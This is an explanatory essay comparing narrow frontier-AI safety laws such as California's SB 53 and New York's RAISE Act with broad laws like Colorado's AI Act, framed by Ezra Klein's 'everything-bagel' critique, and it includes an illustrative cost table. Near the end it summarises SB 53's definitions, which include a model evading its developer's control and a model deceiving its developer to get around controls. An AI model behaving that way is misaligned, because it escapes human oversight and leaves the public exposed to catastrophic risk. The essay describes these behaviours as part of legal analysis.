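# Everything-Bagel Lawmaking and AI Bills: Narrow Frontier-Safety Rules Compared with Broad Multi-Purpose Laws

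## The everything-bagel complaint and the AI bills it is applied to

Everything-bagel lawmaking means adding goals to a law or programme until they endanger its core purpose, the main problem it was meant to solve. A requirement that does not serve the core purpose is an add-on duty. The name comes from an April 2023 New York Times column by the journalist Ezra Klein, who complained that liberal governments in the United States attach so many worthy aims to a housing project or factory subsidy that the work finishes late, goes over budget or never gets done.

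In the column, Klein was writing about buildings and mentioned artificial intelligence only as one of the things that run on computer chips. But legislators drafting AI bills face a similar choice. They can write a law about one danger, such as a catastrophe involving the most capable models, or a law that also covers hiring discrimination, privacy and notices to consumers. Klein did not apply the complaint to that choice in the column, and whether it applies depends on what the complaint was.

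### A building in San Francisco

*The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism* (Klein, 2023) begins with Tahanan, a block of 145 studio flats for chronically homeless people in San Francisco. Its developers finished it in about three years for less than $400,000 a unit. Affordable housing projects in the city typically take six years or longer and cost $600,000 to $700,000 a unit, according to figures Klein cites from a housing research centre at Berkeley.

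Klein attributes the difference to who paid for construction. A San Francisco developer who takes public money must also accept the city's conditions. One ordinance, 14b, steers work to contractors with less than $7 million in average annual revenue. That discourages developers from hiring large firms with a record of finishing on time and leaves a few small firms stretched across many jobs. The Arts Commission reviews the design, and the building must buy its power from the city's utility. The mayor's disability office also conducts its own review, in addition to what federal disability law requires. Rebecca Foster, who runs the fund behind Tahanan, told Klein that the office's inspectors come when the work is done and may find every door threshold two centimetres off. Her team estimates that such rules can delay a project of Tahanan's size by six to nine months and add millions of dollars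 to its cost.

Tahanan avoided most of this because a $50 million gift from Charles and Helen Schwab paid for the early stages and the construction. The city became involved only at the end, when it signed a long lease whose annual payments cover the building's debt. In effect, it agreed to pay for a finished building, so it had little chance to question the design.

Rinzler, Alvarez-Nissen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Homes for the Homeless Fund*, had already found that Tahanan cost about $377,000 a unit and took three years and one month, against a median cost of $642,000 a unit for 25 comparable developments in the city. Their list of the rules Tahanan avoided largely matches Klein's and adds wage monitoring by the city's labour office and a public art requirement. They thought these rules served worthy goals but appeared to make designs more expensive and slower.

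Their account also complicates the story, because Tahanan kept many of the extra requirements. Klein named local hiring requirements among the obstacles, but Tahanan complied with the city's programme for hiring disadvantaged residents, used only union labour and paid prevailing wages. Much of the saving came from small flats, which were about 260 square feet each, against a median of nearly 400 in the comparison buildings. Tahanan cost roughly the same per square foot as other studio-only buildings.

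That does not refute the argument, because the developers believed that ordinary city review would have pushed them into larger units. But it does mean that more of the cost comes from each reviewer's power to change the design, and less from the paperwork. Neither the building's factory-made modules nor its fast-track approval explains the saving by itself. Four projects that used such modules had a median cost of about $626,000 a unit, and seven that used the same approval law had a median of about $681,000. Still, this is one building with an unusually determined team, so nobody can tell from it what any single rule cost.

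### The chip-factory subsidies

Klein's other case was federal. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provides $52.7 billion to revive American semiconductor manufacturing, $39 billion of it in incentives, according to *CHIPS Program Office Launches Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that runs the scheme. The industry's own association estimates that building and operating a plant costs about 30 percent more over ten years in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. Klein searched the rules for awarding the money for a serious effort to close that gap, but found new requirements instead.

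Those rules are in NIST's *CHIPS Incentives Program* (2023), a 75-page funding notice. Applicants had to write an equity strategy for bringing economically disadvantaged people into the workforce and a plan for recruiting construction workers, including women. The department strongly encouraged them to sign agreements with building unions. Anyone who wanted more than $150 million in direct funding had to present a plan for workers' child care. Applicants also had to explain how they would include small, minority-owned, veteran-owned and women-owned suppliers, for instance by splitting contracts into smaller lots. The rules also covered a climate plan and investments in the local community, such as housing or schools.

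Some of these requirements came from Congress. Under the Act, applicants are eligible only if they commit to worker and community investment, and the programme's listed objectives include the inclusion of disadvantaged people and small businesses. An official who dropped the community commitments to save time would have broken the statute. The department chose the child-care plan itself, as a specific way to carry out a duty that Congress had stated in general terms. So in one of the two cases that gave the complaint its name, it was already hard to separate the core purpose from the add-ons.

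### What Klein claimed, and Yglesias before him

Klein argued that the damage comes from standards accumulating, rather than from any single one, in an industry where the country had already fallen far behind on cost. He did not predict that a child-care plan would sink the chip programme, and wrote that companies building plants this expensive "can figure out child care". But officials add process with enthusiasm, and "the additions are rarely matched by deletions". Klein also granted that bundling is sometimes right, and gave the example of bringing the supply chain for renewable energy home.

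He asks how many goals are too many but doesn't give a number. He does say the danger grows where failure is possible and the margin is thin, drawing on a contrast from the economist Adam Ozimek. If a highway costs too much, the government spends more and still gets a highway, but an industry that has to compete with Taiwan either succeeds or fails.

The columnist Matthew Yglesias had made much the same case three weeks earlier, without using the bagel metaphor. In Slow Boring's *Does Joe Biden mean what he says on industrial policy?*, he argued that cultivating a chosen industry means setting priorities. If chips matter strategically, the administration should ease permits and visas and let other causes wait. If they don't, diverting the chip money to child care is shrewd bureaucratic politics. He complained that Biden seemed to believe chips mattered strategically while his officials acted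 as if they didn't.

In a follow-up, Slow Boring's *Every policy objective, all the time, all at once*, Yglesias conceded that legislators have to trade favours to pass anything, and that an agency can sensibly pursue conflicting goals. National parks, for example, protect wildlife and also receive tourists, who need car parks. Officials can balance those aims as long as they admit the tension, but he worried about officials who no longer believed there was a trade-off.

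### The replies

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told Klein that the extra criteria served the main goal. A new plant would need 7,000 to 9,000 workers, she said, and almost nobody in the building trades was out of work. A company that failed to attract women as welders and pipe fitters would not succeed, so it had to think about child care. She called the criteria nudges. That word fits the supplier outreach, much of which is optional under the notice, better than the child-care plan, which was mandatory for large applicants.

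Klein found this persuasive for training partnerships but doubted that it applied to supplier diversity or community investment. Yglesias agreed that child care might widen the pool of workers, but thought it ridiculous to suppose that a prescriptive federal mandate made hiring easier. Joel Dodge, an industrial-policy specialist at Vanderbilt, defended Raimondo in the Washington Monthly in April 2025. He pointed out that the chipmaker Micron was building a day-care centre across the street from its Idaho headquarters and had bought land for another in New York, because it needed staff. The example supports both sides, since it suggests that the condition cost firms little, but also that some of them would have provided child care without it.

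Dodge's main evidence was demand. Companies sent in some 600 statements of interest and asked for $70 billion, nearly double the money available. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was also running its Phoenix plant with better yields than its plants in Taiwan. This rebuts the fear that the conditions would scare applicants away. It mostly doesn't rebut Klein's point about cost, because a firm will accept many conditions for a share of $39 billion, and those conditions can still make the factory more expensive.

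Dodge also argued that too few conditions can make a project fail. After secret negotiations, New York offered Amazon about $3 billion in incentives for a new headquarters, with modest obligations. Public anger followed, and Amazon pulled out in February 2019. State legislators later wrote conditions on jobs, emissions, training and wages into a $10 billion chip subsidy, and Micron announced a $100 billion investment in October 2022. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the deals differed in secrecy, site and industry, and Micron also had the prospect of federal subsidies. Dodge concedes that too many conditions could also stop a project.

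In *Don't Workers Deserve the Everything Bagel?*, published within three weeks of the column, Beachy (2023) replied for the BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups. He accepted that some goals clash but defended combining those that align, using the example of the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 climate law that Klein had also criticised. He cited Princeton research in which a 10 percent rise in domestic sourcing raised the cost of solar projects by 1 percent, and a 20 percent rise in wages raised the cost of solar and wind projects by 2 to 6 percent. He also pointed out that Klein had mistakenly quoted an attack on buy-American rules that concerned a separate infrastructure statute. Under the climate law, a developer who buys American earns a bonus on a tax credit, and one who doesn't can still claim the credit. An optional bonus cannot stop a project the way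 a funding condition can, so simply counting a law's goals will overstate the burden it imposes.

Other defenders made a political argument. The American Prospect's *Building Power Is Not Optional* (2023) warned that Klein underrated how fragile the support for these programmes was. Betony Jones, who ran labour policy at the Department of Energy under Biden, told Roberts (2026) in *A limited defense of Biden’s Everything Bagel Industrial Policy* that climate bills had failed for decades until one offered something to unions and left-behind communities. It made no sense to her to blame the programme's troubles on the provisions that had won the votes.

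Jones later co-wrote *The Receipts*, a Roosevelt Institute report that draws on interviews with more than a dozen private-sector actors (Jones and Peck, 2026). It found firms more receptive than sceptics had predicted to the community benefits plans that the department had required. Jones told Roberts that none of the firms described the plans as an insurmountable obstacle, and that the real delays came from permits and contracts. This is better evidence than punditry, but Jones was assessing a policy she had helped design. The companies she describes had also all received the money, so they don't include any that read the conditions and decided against taking it.

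Ishimatsu (2025), writing from inside affordable housing, rejected the premise altogether. *The Promise of “Everything Bagel Liberalism”* argued that people should want housing to serve more than one purpose, and compared the product of a ruthless hunt for low cost to government cheese on stale bread. But Ishimatsu allowed for honest disagreement about which goals to include and how many. Klein, Yglesias, Beachy and Dodge ended up close to that position. All of them accept that one law may serve several goals and that it can carry too many. They disagree about whether the American programmes had passed that point, and none of them measured the combined cost of the conditions, on which Klein's argument depends.

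### The abundance agenda

In March 2025 Klein and the journalist Derek Thompson included the complaint in their book *Abundance*. The abundance agenda is the view that government should make it easier to build and supply what people need, partly by removing accumulated rules and procedures. Its usual targets are zoning, environmental review and the conditions officials attach to public spending. Klein and Thompson argue that since the 1970s American liberals have worked harder at blocking bad development than at promoting good projects. Politicians quickly took up the idea. In June 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, invoked the book when he signed two bills that cut back the state's environmental review law to speed up housing.

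Klein and Thompson's argument differs from plain deregulation, at least on paper, because they want a government that accomplishes more. Critics doubt that the distinction will hold up in politics, and Jones told Roberts that some of the people who picked up the idea had already turned it into a push for deregulation. It is also possible to accept only part of the argument, as Dodge does in supporting faster permits for clean energy while defending the conditions attached to chip funding.

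### Two families of AI law

Legislators are adding AI rules quickly enough to raise the question of how those rules accumulate. According to *Congress, State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), a survey by the law firm Goodwin, states were considering more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, after 150 became law in 2025. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025), written for startups, distinguishes broad "comprehensive" frameworks, rules for particular uses, and technical obligations on developers.

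The bagel complaint applies most directly to two families of law. A narrow frontier law places duties on the developers of frontier models and concerns catastrophic risk. A frontier model is a very capable general-purpose AI model, usually defined in statute as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Catastrophic risk in these laws is roughly the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The standard example is California's SB 53 of 2025, which Rumage (2025) counts among the state laws that could become a blueprint for national standards. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wrote the fast-track housing law that Tahanan used.

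A broad algorithmic-harm law covers many AI systems and many users. It imposes duties on discrimination, notice and assessment, and often on privacy or work. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is the standard example. It addresses discrimination in consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing, school admission or medical care.

Both kinds of law depend on the distinction between developers and deployers. The developer is the organisation that makes an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on customers, applicants or workers. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants and a hospital uses it to choose nurses, the firm is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. A frontier law binds a small number of developers, while a broad law can reach every bank, landlord and employer that buys the software, and most of them have no AI engineers.

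Many AI bills are neither narrow frontier-safety rules nor broad multi-purpose laws. Fortune (2026) reported in June that state lawmakers had stepped back from wide-ranging bills, including ones to hold developers accountable for bias, after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed them. They were returning with more targeted bills, many of them about settings where people encounter AI without knowing it. A bill on how chatbots interact with children, for example, is narrow but doesn't address catastrophic risk. So evidence that narrow bills fare better is not necessarily evidence for frontier-safety bills.

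All of these state laws are exposed to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law (or of local law by state law). In 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*. The ban was itself an unrelated provision added to a larger bill, and it had run into Senate rules against extraneous matter in budget bills. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that, by Goodwin's account, would make the states' frontier approach national and block certain state laws on AI development for three years. The breadth of a bill with preemption depends on both the duties it imposes and the duties it removes, because it can impose few of its own and still override many imposed by other governments.

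## What overloading means for a regulation rather than a building project

A housing project produces homes, which anyone can count. If a city's conditions delay a block of flats by nine months, the tenants wait nine months longer, and nobody wanted the delay for its own sake. A regulation consists of rules, so having many of them is little evidence that it is overloaded. Critics who call it overloaded first have to say what it should produce.

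The two obvious measures of an AI law's success are how much harm it prevents, whether a catastrophe or people being wrongly refused loans, and how much AI is built and used. Suppose a law requires safety tests, and a developer holds back a new model for two months to run them. The delay is a two-month loss in AI built and used, but its effect on harm depends on what the tests found. Legislators may have passed the law so that developers would hold back dangerous models.

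Whether a clause counts as an add-on depends on what the bill is meant to produce. SB 1047, the California frontier-safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, also provided for CalCompute, a public programme to give academics and startups computing power. If the bill was meant to prevent catastrophes, CalCompute was the add-on. But the Federalist Society's *Asking the Right Questions About AI*, an essay that applies abundance ideas to state policy, argues that government should put more AI in the hands of people working on public problems. It praises CalCompute as an overlooked merit of the bill and criticises reporting duties on developers.

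Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, describes the method clearly in *How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish* (2025). He says policymakers should name a substantive goal and work backwards to the procedures that serve it. His goal is human flourishing, which surely includes protection from AI-assisted attacks, but he narrows it when he asks which procedures will encourage the development and diffusion of AI. In *How Can You Regulate AI*, he argues that the greater threat is beneficial AI arriving too slowly, and he weighs the "guaranteed" harm of delayed medical breakthroughs against speculative harms. Delay does cause harm, but whether a particular audit would delay a particular drug is also a guess.

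### Abundance ideas in technology policy

The best-known use of the bagel complaint in technology policy still concerns construction. In 2021 Congress appropriated $42.5 billion for the BEAD programme to bring high-speed internet to places without it. AEI's *Two Cheers for Abundance* (2026) lists the conditions federal officials attached, including preferences on union labour, wages, minority-owned contractors and climate. On a Lawfare podcast, *Derek Thompson on Abundance and a New Political Order* (DiResta, Frazier and colleagues, 2025), Thompson said an unnamed official in a southern state had described to him three years of paperwork and revisions that ended with no broadband built. He asked whether Democrats wanted to take every piece of legislation and "lard it up with so many riders" that it could not achieve its goals.

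The lesson of the broadband program depends on who wrote its conditions, which is disputed. Washington Monthly's *The Broadband Story Abundance Liberals Like Ezra Klein Got Wrong* (2025) reports that Bharat Ramamurti, a former Biden adviser, blamed a compromise with Senate Republicans, who wanted to guard against waste and give large internet providers more chances to protect their interests. If he is right, much of the process came from bargaining and industry pressure, and less from progressive enthusiasm. The Trump administration later dropped the conditions, and AEI credits that with saving an estimated $21 billion. AEI also notes that the administration was threatening to add a new condition about AI regulation.

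People who extend the idea from cables to AI rules disagree about whose burdens to lift. Chilson (2025), testifying to a House subcommittee for the Abundance Institute, called overregulation the biggest threat to competition in AI. The law professor Nicholas Bagley also dislikes procedure, but he worries about its effect on regulators. In *The Procedure Fetish*, an essay for the Niskanen Center, he argues that court challenges, rulemaking requirements and hiring rules keep agencies from doing their jobs, including protecting consumers and workers. Applied to AI, his argument would support a regulator that can hire quickly and write rules without years of litigation. AEI accepts the case for removing barriers but distrusts remedies like Bagley's, because interests that want to capture an agency have more to gain if it is stronger.

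Thompson's remarks are consistent with both. He credited the environmental laws of the 1970s with cleaning the air and water, and said government can take pollution into account where markets can't. The abundance movement has no agreed position on AI. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, a hostile survey, found that one of the movement's umbrella groups lists AI among five core policy areas. Yet Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the movement's 2025 conference, recalled saying of AI, "We want nothing to do with that." The article also notes that companies are building data centres rapidly, often over the objections of neighbours who rely on the hearings and lawsuits that abundance writers deplore.

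### Three kinds of overload

"Overloaded" can describe at least three different failures of a regulation. This division is a reconstruction that Klein does not make himself, but most complaints about AI laws fit one of the three.

*Passage overload* means that a bill cannot pass because it has too many goals. Each new goal can bring new opponents, and a legislator who likes nine sections may vote no because of the tenth. Defeat alone is poor evidence of overload, since most bills fail. The evidence is better if a governor or a bloc of legislators names a particular provision as the reason for opposing the bill, or if the same chamber soon passes a stripped-down version. An investigator would also have to count the votes that the extra provisions attracted.

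*Compliance overload* means that a law has too many duties for the covered firms to carry out properly. Signs would include firms withdrawing useful products, skipping duties, or moving safety engineers from testing to paperwork. High compliance costs are weaker evidence, because an expensive duty may be worth the money. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, cites the European Union's data protection regulation. Fortune 500 companies spent around $16 million each to comply with it, and medium-sized businesses spent $3 million. The smaller firms almost certainly spent a larger share of their revenue. These figures don't show which duties were excessive or what the public got in return.

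Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, complained that the state's broad law would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI", a remark Thierer quoted in testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*. Polis was making a prediction, since legislators had postponed the law before any firm had to comply with it.

*Enforcement overload* means that a law imposes more duties than its agency can check. The evidence for it would be missed deadlines, vacant posts, unread reports, and cases brought only against the easiest targets. Frazier's example is California's privacy agency, which fell behind on its deadlines for writing rules, so a court delayed the date when they could take effect. That agency was enforcing a law about one subject, so a law can overload its enforcers without having many goals if it covers enough firms or takes effect before the agency has the staff.

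Each kind of overload also has its own remedies. Legislators can reduce passage overload by splitting a bill, and compliance overload by cutting duties or exempting small firms. They can reduce enforcement overload without cutting any duties. Frazier proposes a sunrise clause, under which a law takes effect only once the regulator has shown that it can enforce it. Funding also helps, and New York's narrow frontier law, the RAISE Act, charges large developers fees to support its disclosure programme, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

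### A formula for compliance load

Counting a law's duties is a bad way to measure what it costs firms to comply. A simple formula does better:

**Compliance load = the sum, over all duties, of (firms covered × systems per firm × repetitions a year × cost each time)**

The figures below are invented. They compare a narrow law that imposes costly duties on eight developers with a broad law that imposes cheap duties on 20,000 deployers.

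| Duty | Firms | Systems per firm | Times a year | Cost each time | Yearly load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow law: company-wide safety plan | 8 | 1 | 1 | $2,000,000 | $16 million |
| Narrow law: report on a model release | 8 | 3 | 2 | $500,000 | $24 million |
| Broad law: impact assessment | 20,000 | 3 | 1 | $4,000 | $240 million |
| Broad law: update of consumer notices | 20,000 | 3 | 2 | $250 | $30 million |

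Each law has two duties. The broad law costs $270 million a year and the narrow one $40 million, even though each deployer under the broad law pays only $13,500 and each developer under the narrow law pays $5 million. Which law costs more depends heavily on who is exempt. If legislators exempted small businesses and left 2,000 deployers covered, the broad law would cost $27 million, less than the narrow one. The two laws would cost the same if the broad one covered just under 3,000 deployers.

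Totals can mislead because they don't show the burden relative to revenue. A developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 1 percent of it on the narrow law, while a landlord with $500,000 would spend 2.7 percent on the broad one. The formula also omits benefits, so the broad law might still do more net good if it prevented enough discrimination. Finally, the formula adds duties as if they never interact. One document may satisfy two duties, which lowers the true load, but two reviews may also contradict each other or have to happen in sequence, which raises it. The strongest form of the everything-bagel complaint is about these added burdens, which a simple sum leaves out.

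The volume of paperwork also affects enforcement. The eight developers produce 56 plans and reports a year, while the deployers produce 60,000 impact assessments. If the laws required firms to file these documents, an agency able to read 600 of them could cover everything from the developers but only 1 percent of the deployers' assessments. This comparison somewhat overstates the narrow law's advantage, because judging a report on a frontier model takes scarcer expertise.

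AI itself may change the cost of each compliance document. In March 2026 Lawfare ran a podcast about a paper by Cullen O'Keefe and Frazier on AI systems that automate compliance. If such systems cut the cost of each document by nine-tenths, the broad law's total compliance cost would fall the most in this example, from $270 million to $27 million. The agency would still have 60,000 assessments to read, unless it automated that work too.

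### A test for add-on duties

A requirement is an add-on if the law would serve its core purpose at least as well without it. This test gives quite different results for four common duties in a bill about catastrophic risk.

Whistleblower protection belongs in a frontier-safety bill. Most of what a government learns about a developer's safety work comes from the developer, and employees are best placed to know when a published report is false. Fear of dismissal would keep some of them quiet. Legislators can still disagree about how much the protection adds. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California's SB 53 includes it, while the RAISE Act has a registration scheme for developers instead. The protection belongs only so far as it covers warnings about catastrophic risk, so a clause for employees who report unpaid overtime would be an add-on.

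Audit requirements are harder to judge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a version of the act that required large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their safety protocols, and then to publish a summary. The requirement plainly serves the law's core purpose, since an outsider may find what the company missed or hid. But Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, objects that too few people have the skills to do such audits, and that auditors have not prevented "greenwashing" in environmental policy. If the only available auditors would make superficial checks, the law would lose nothing without the requirement, which would then fail the test despite its relevance. The verdict therefore depends on the supply of skilled auditors, and it could change as the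 profession grows.

A rule requiring employers to report jobs they had replaced with AI fails the test. The information may be valuable to a labour department, but it would not make a mass-casualty attack any less likely. A rule requiring a developer to report that it had dismissed its safety team would pass, even though both rules concern lost jobs.

A bias assessment of hiring software also fails, because evidence that a program ranks women fairly is almost useless for judging whether a frontier model can help someone make a weapon. The same assessment is central to Colorado's law, where a test for weapons knowledge would be the add-on. A law can cover many firms and decisions without being overloaded, as long as every duty serves one purpose.

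A catastrophic-risk bill may need the bias assessment to pass because a group of legislators insists on it. Removing the assessment would then hurt the core purpose, in the sense that there would be no law. It's better to treat the question of passage separately and apply the test to the law as if it had already passed. The assessment is then an add-on that wins votes, and the bill's sponsors can ask whether those votes are worth the compliance and enforcement load.

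### Frazier's case against the narrow and the broad law

Frazier's *From Paralysis to Progress* applies the abundance argument directly to AI laws. He wrote the essay for a Yale Journal on Regulation blog while Congress was considering the 2025 ban on state AI rules. He was also a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute by the time he and Bagley recorded a podcast on abundance and AI.

Frazier argues that procedures often fail to work as intended, because organised groups dominate them, as homeowners dominate zoning hearings, and because agencies lack the staff to run them. Even procedures that work as planned can consume the resources they were meant to direct. Federal environmental impact statements, he says, take an average of three years for certain projects, and some builders never start because of the delay and uncertainty. On AI, he grants that New York's proposed audits, Colorado's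 reporting duties and a Vermont proposal for a new AI agency might each look prudent in isolation, but he wants readers to adopt "a strong presumption of procedure-induced paralysis".

Cost and uncertainty can deter a software company as they deter a house-builder. But the zoning example depends on neighbours who can block a project, and the RAISE Act has no equivalent to them. In his reply to Frazier, *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025), the Houston law professor Peter Salib points out that the bill barred private lawsuits and left enforcement to the attorney general.

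Frazier's worry about accumulation also depends on the rules covering the same firms, and these mostly don't. A hospital in Denver that buys hiring software falls under Colorado's approach but not New York's. The RAISE Act also mostly excluded the small startups and public-interest projects that Frazier worries about, since by Salib's account it applied to companies spending more than $100 million on training. Frazier doesn't estimate the load of either law, but if the figures were anything like the invented ones above, his concern about paperwork would count much more against Colorado's law than New York's.

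Frazier's separate paper on the New York bill, *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, makes more specific objections. He argued that a $10 million fine might be trivial for a very large company but put a smaller lab out of business, and that a short-staffed attorney general might pursue small labs because they have weaker lawyers. He also objected that terms such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" would leave judges with little technical training to settle questions that researchers dispute. Salib answered that such criticisms "tip easily into fully general objections", since every law contains some vague terms and every enforcer has limited staff. He is sceptical of most AI regulation himself, but thought that the RAISE Act did better than the average AI bill on exactly the points Frazier raised.

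Salib is persuasive on this. A critic can't use an objection that applies to every law to show that a particular law is overloaded, unless the critic shows that it applies to that law with unusual force. Frazier comes closest with the shortage of auditors, which is specific to frontier AI. Project DISCO's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?*, an industry critique, made the opposite objection, that the bill placed duties only on the developers of frontier models and neglected everyone else in the chain that brings AI to users. If that is right, the narrow law needed to be broader to prevent harm.

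New York then amended the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that a company must now have more than $500 million in annual revenue to count as a large developer, the same threshold as in SB 53. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The revenue threshold largely addresses the concern about small labs. The lower fines strengthen Frazier's other point, because $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue.

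Frazier's preferred alternative gives another reason to treat the two kinds of law differently. He wants regulators to define measurable outcomes and let companies decide how to reach them, and AEI similarly favours performance rules and liability for actual harm. This works fairly well for discrimination, because an investigator can compare how often a program rejects different groups, but badly for catastrophes, because regulators need to act before one happens and a company that caused one might be unable to pay for the damage. A frontier law therefore has to rely on what regulators can observe beforehand, such as tests, plans or incident reports, and much of that will look like procedure.

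Frazier rejected the RAISE Act's requirement of "appropriate" safeguards as too vague, although it let companies choose their own precautions and so was fairly close to the flexible kind of rule he recommends. He could reply that he wants clear standards built on technical consensus, but he acknowledges that there is no consensus yet on adequate protections.

One of his objections, about who should legislate, applies equally to both laws. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer group California, Colorado, Illinois and New York as states imposing their will on the rest of the country. If only Congress should regulate AI, a state's frontier law is as improper as its discrimination law, however light either may be. Salib answered in June 2025 that one state law could not create a patchwork and that other states could copy it. New York did borrow California's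 revenue threshold, but differences remain. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company covered by both has to plan for the shorter deadline.

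## What a narrow frontier law requires

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois all derive from SB 1047, a stricter California bill that failed. State Senator Scott Wiener, whose 2017 housing law gave Tahanan its fast-track approval, wrote the bill in 2024 to prevent catastrophes involving the most expensive AI models. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators, summarises what SB 1047 would have required.

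The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to carry out a full shutdown. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and updated the rules on which models were covered. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to assess whether their customers meant to train a covered model.

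A developer whose model killed people or damaged property could have been fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. These duties were heavy, but nearly all served one purpose. The main exception was CalCompute, the public computing programme.

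### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it regulated models by their size instead of the risk of their use. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

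His first objection suits a bill about catastrophes, since a small model that helps someone make a weapon is as bad as a large one. His second fits less well, because critical decisions and sensitive data are the concerns of a broad algorithmic-harm law, and a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before any bank or hospital uses it. Newsom never complained that SB 1047 had too many goals, and if anything he wanted it to take account of more things, so the veto is poor evidence that extra goals make AI bills fail.

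Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and a year after vetoing SB 1047 he signed SB 53. The new law has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and adds a revenue threshold, so it depends even more on size. Either Newsom changed his mind about regulating by size, or he cared more about how heavy the duties were than his veto message suggests.

### Who falls under SB 53

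After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting, and in July Wiener rewrote SB 53 around those recommendations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), creates two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The threshold of 10^26 operations includes later fine-tuning, and 10,000 chips each performing a quadrillion operations a second would take nearly four months to reach it. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier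 developers. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models had crossed the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, though it expected other major labs to follow soon.

A startup with $50 million in revenue that trains a model above the threshold has to publish a short report and tell the state about serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. A bank with $10 billion in revenue that uses the same model to answer customers has no duties.

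The duties concern catastrophic risk. Passing the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage isn't enough by itself. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, the harm must come from a single incident, and it must happen in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
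- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The law doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as damage. It also doesn't count harm from information that anyone could have found in much the same form without an AI model. Because the harm must come from a "single incident," the law would probably not treat 100,000 unrelated frauds as a catastrophe, even if criminals used a model to commit them all and victims lost $2 billion in total.

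### From framework to fine

A large developer's first duty is to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including the thresholds for deciding that a model could be dangerous, the precautions it then takes, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

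The second duty is to publish a transparency report with each model release. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses, and large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Companies can put all this in a system card, the technical document many already publish with a new model.

Release reports come too late if a model causes trouble inside the company that built it. Large developers must therefore also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

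When something goes wrong, a frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident covers four events:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and death or injury results;
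- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law also forbids retaliation against employees who warn the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. But it protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A late amendment removed contractors, so an outside tester who finds a serious flaw isn't covered. Winshell (2025) criticises these limits in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report a violation of the Act, though that law helps them less if they report something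 dangerous but legal.

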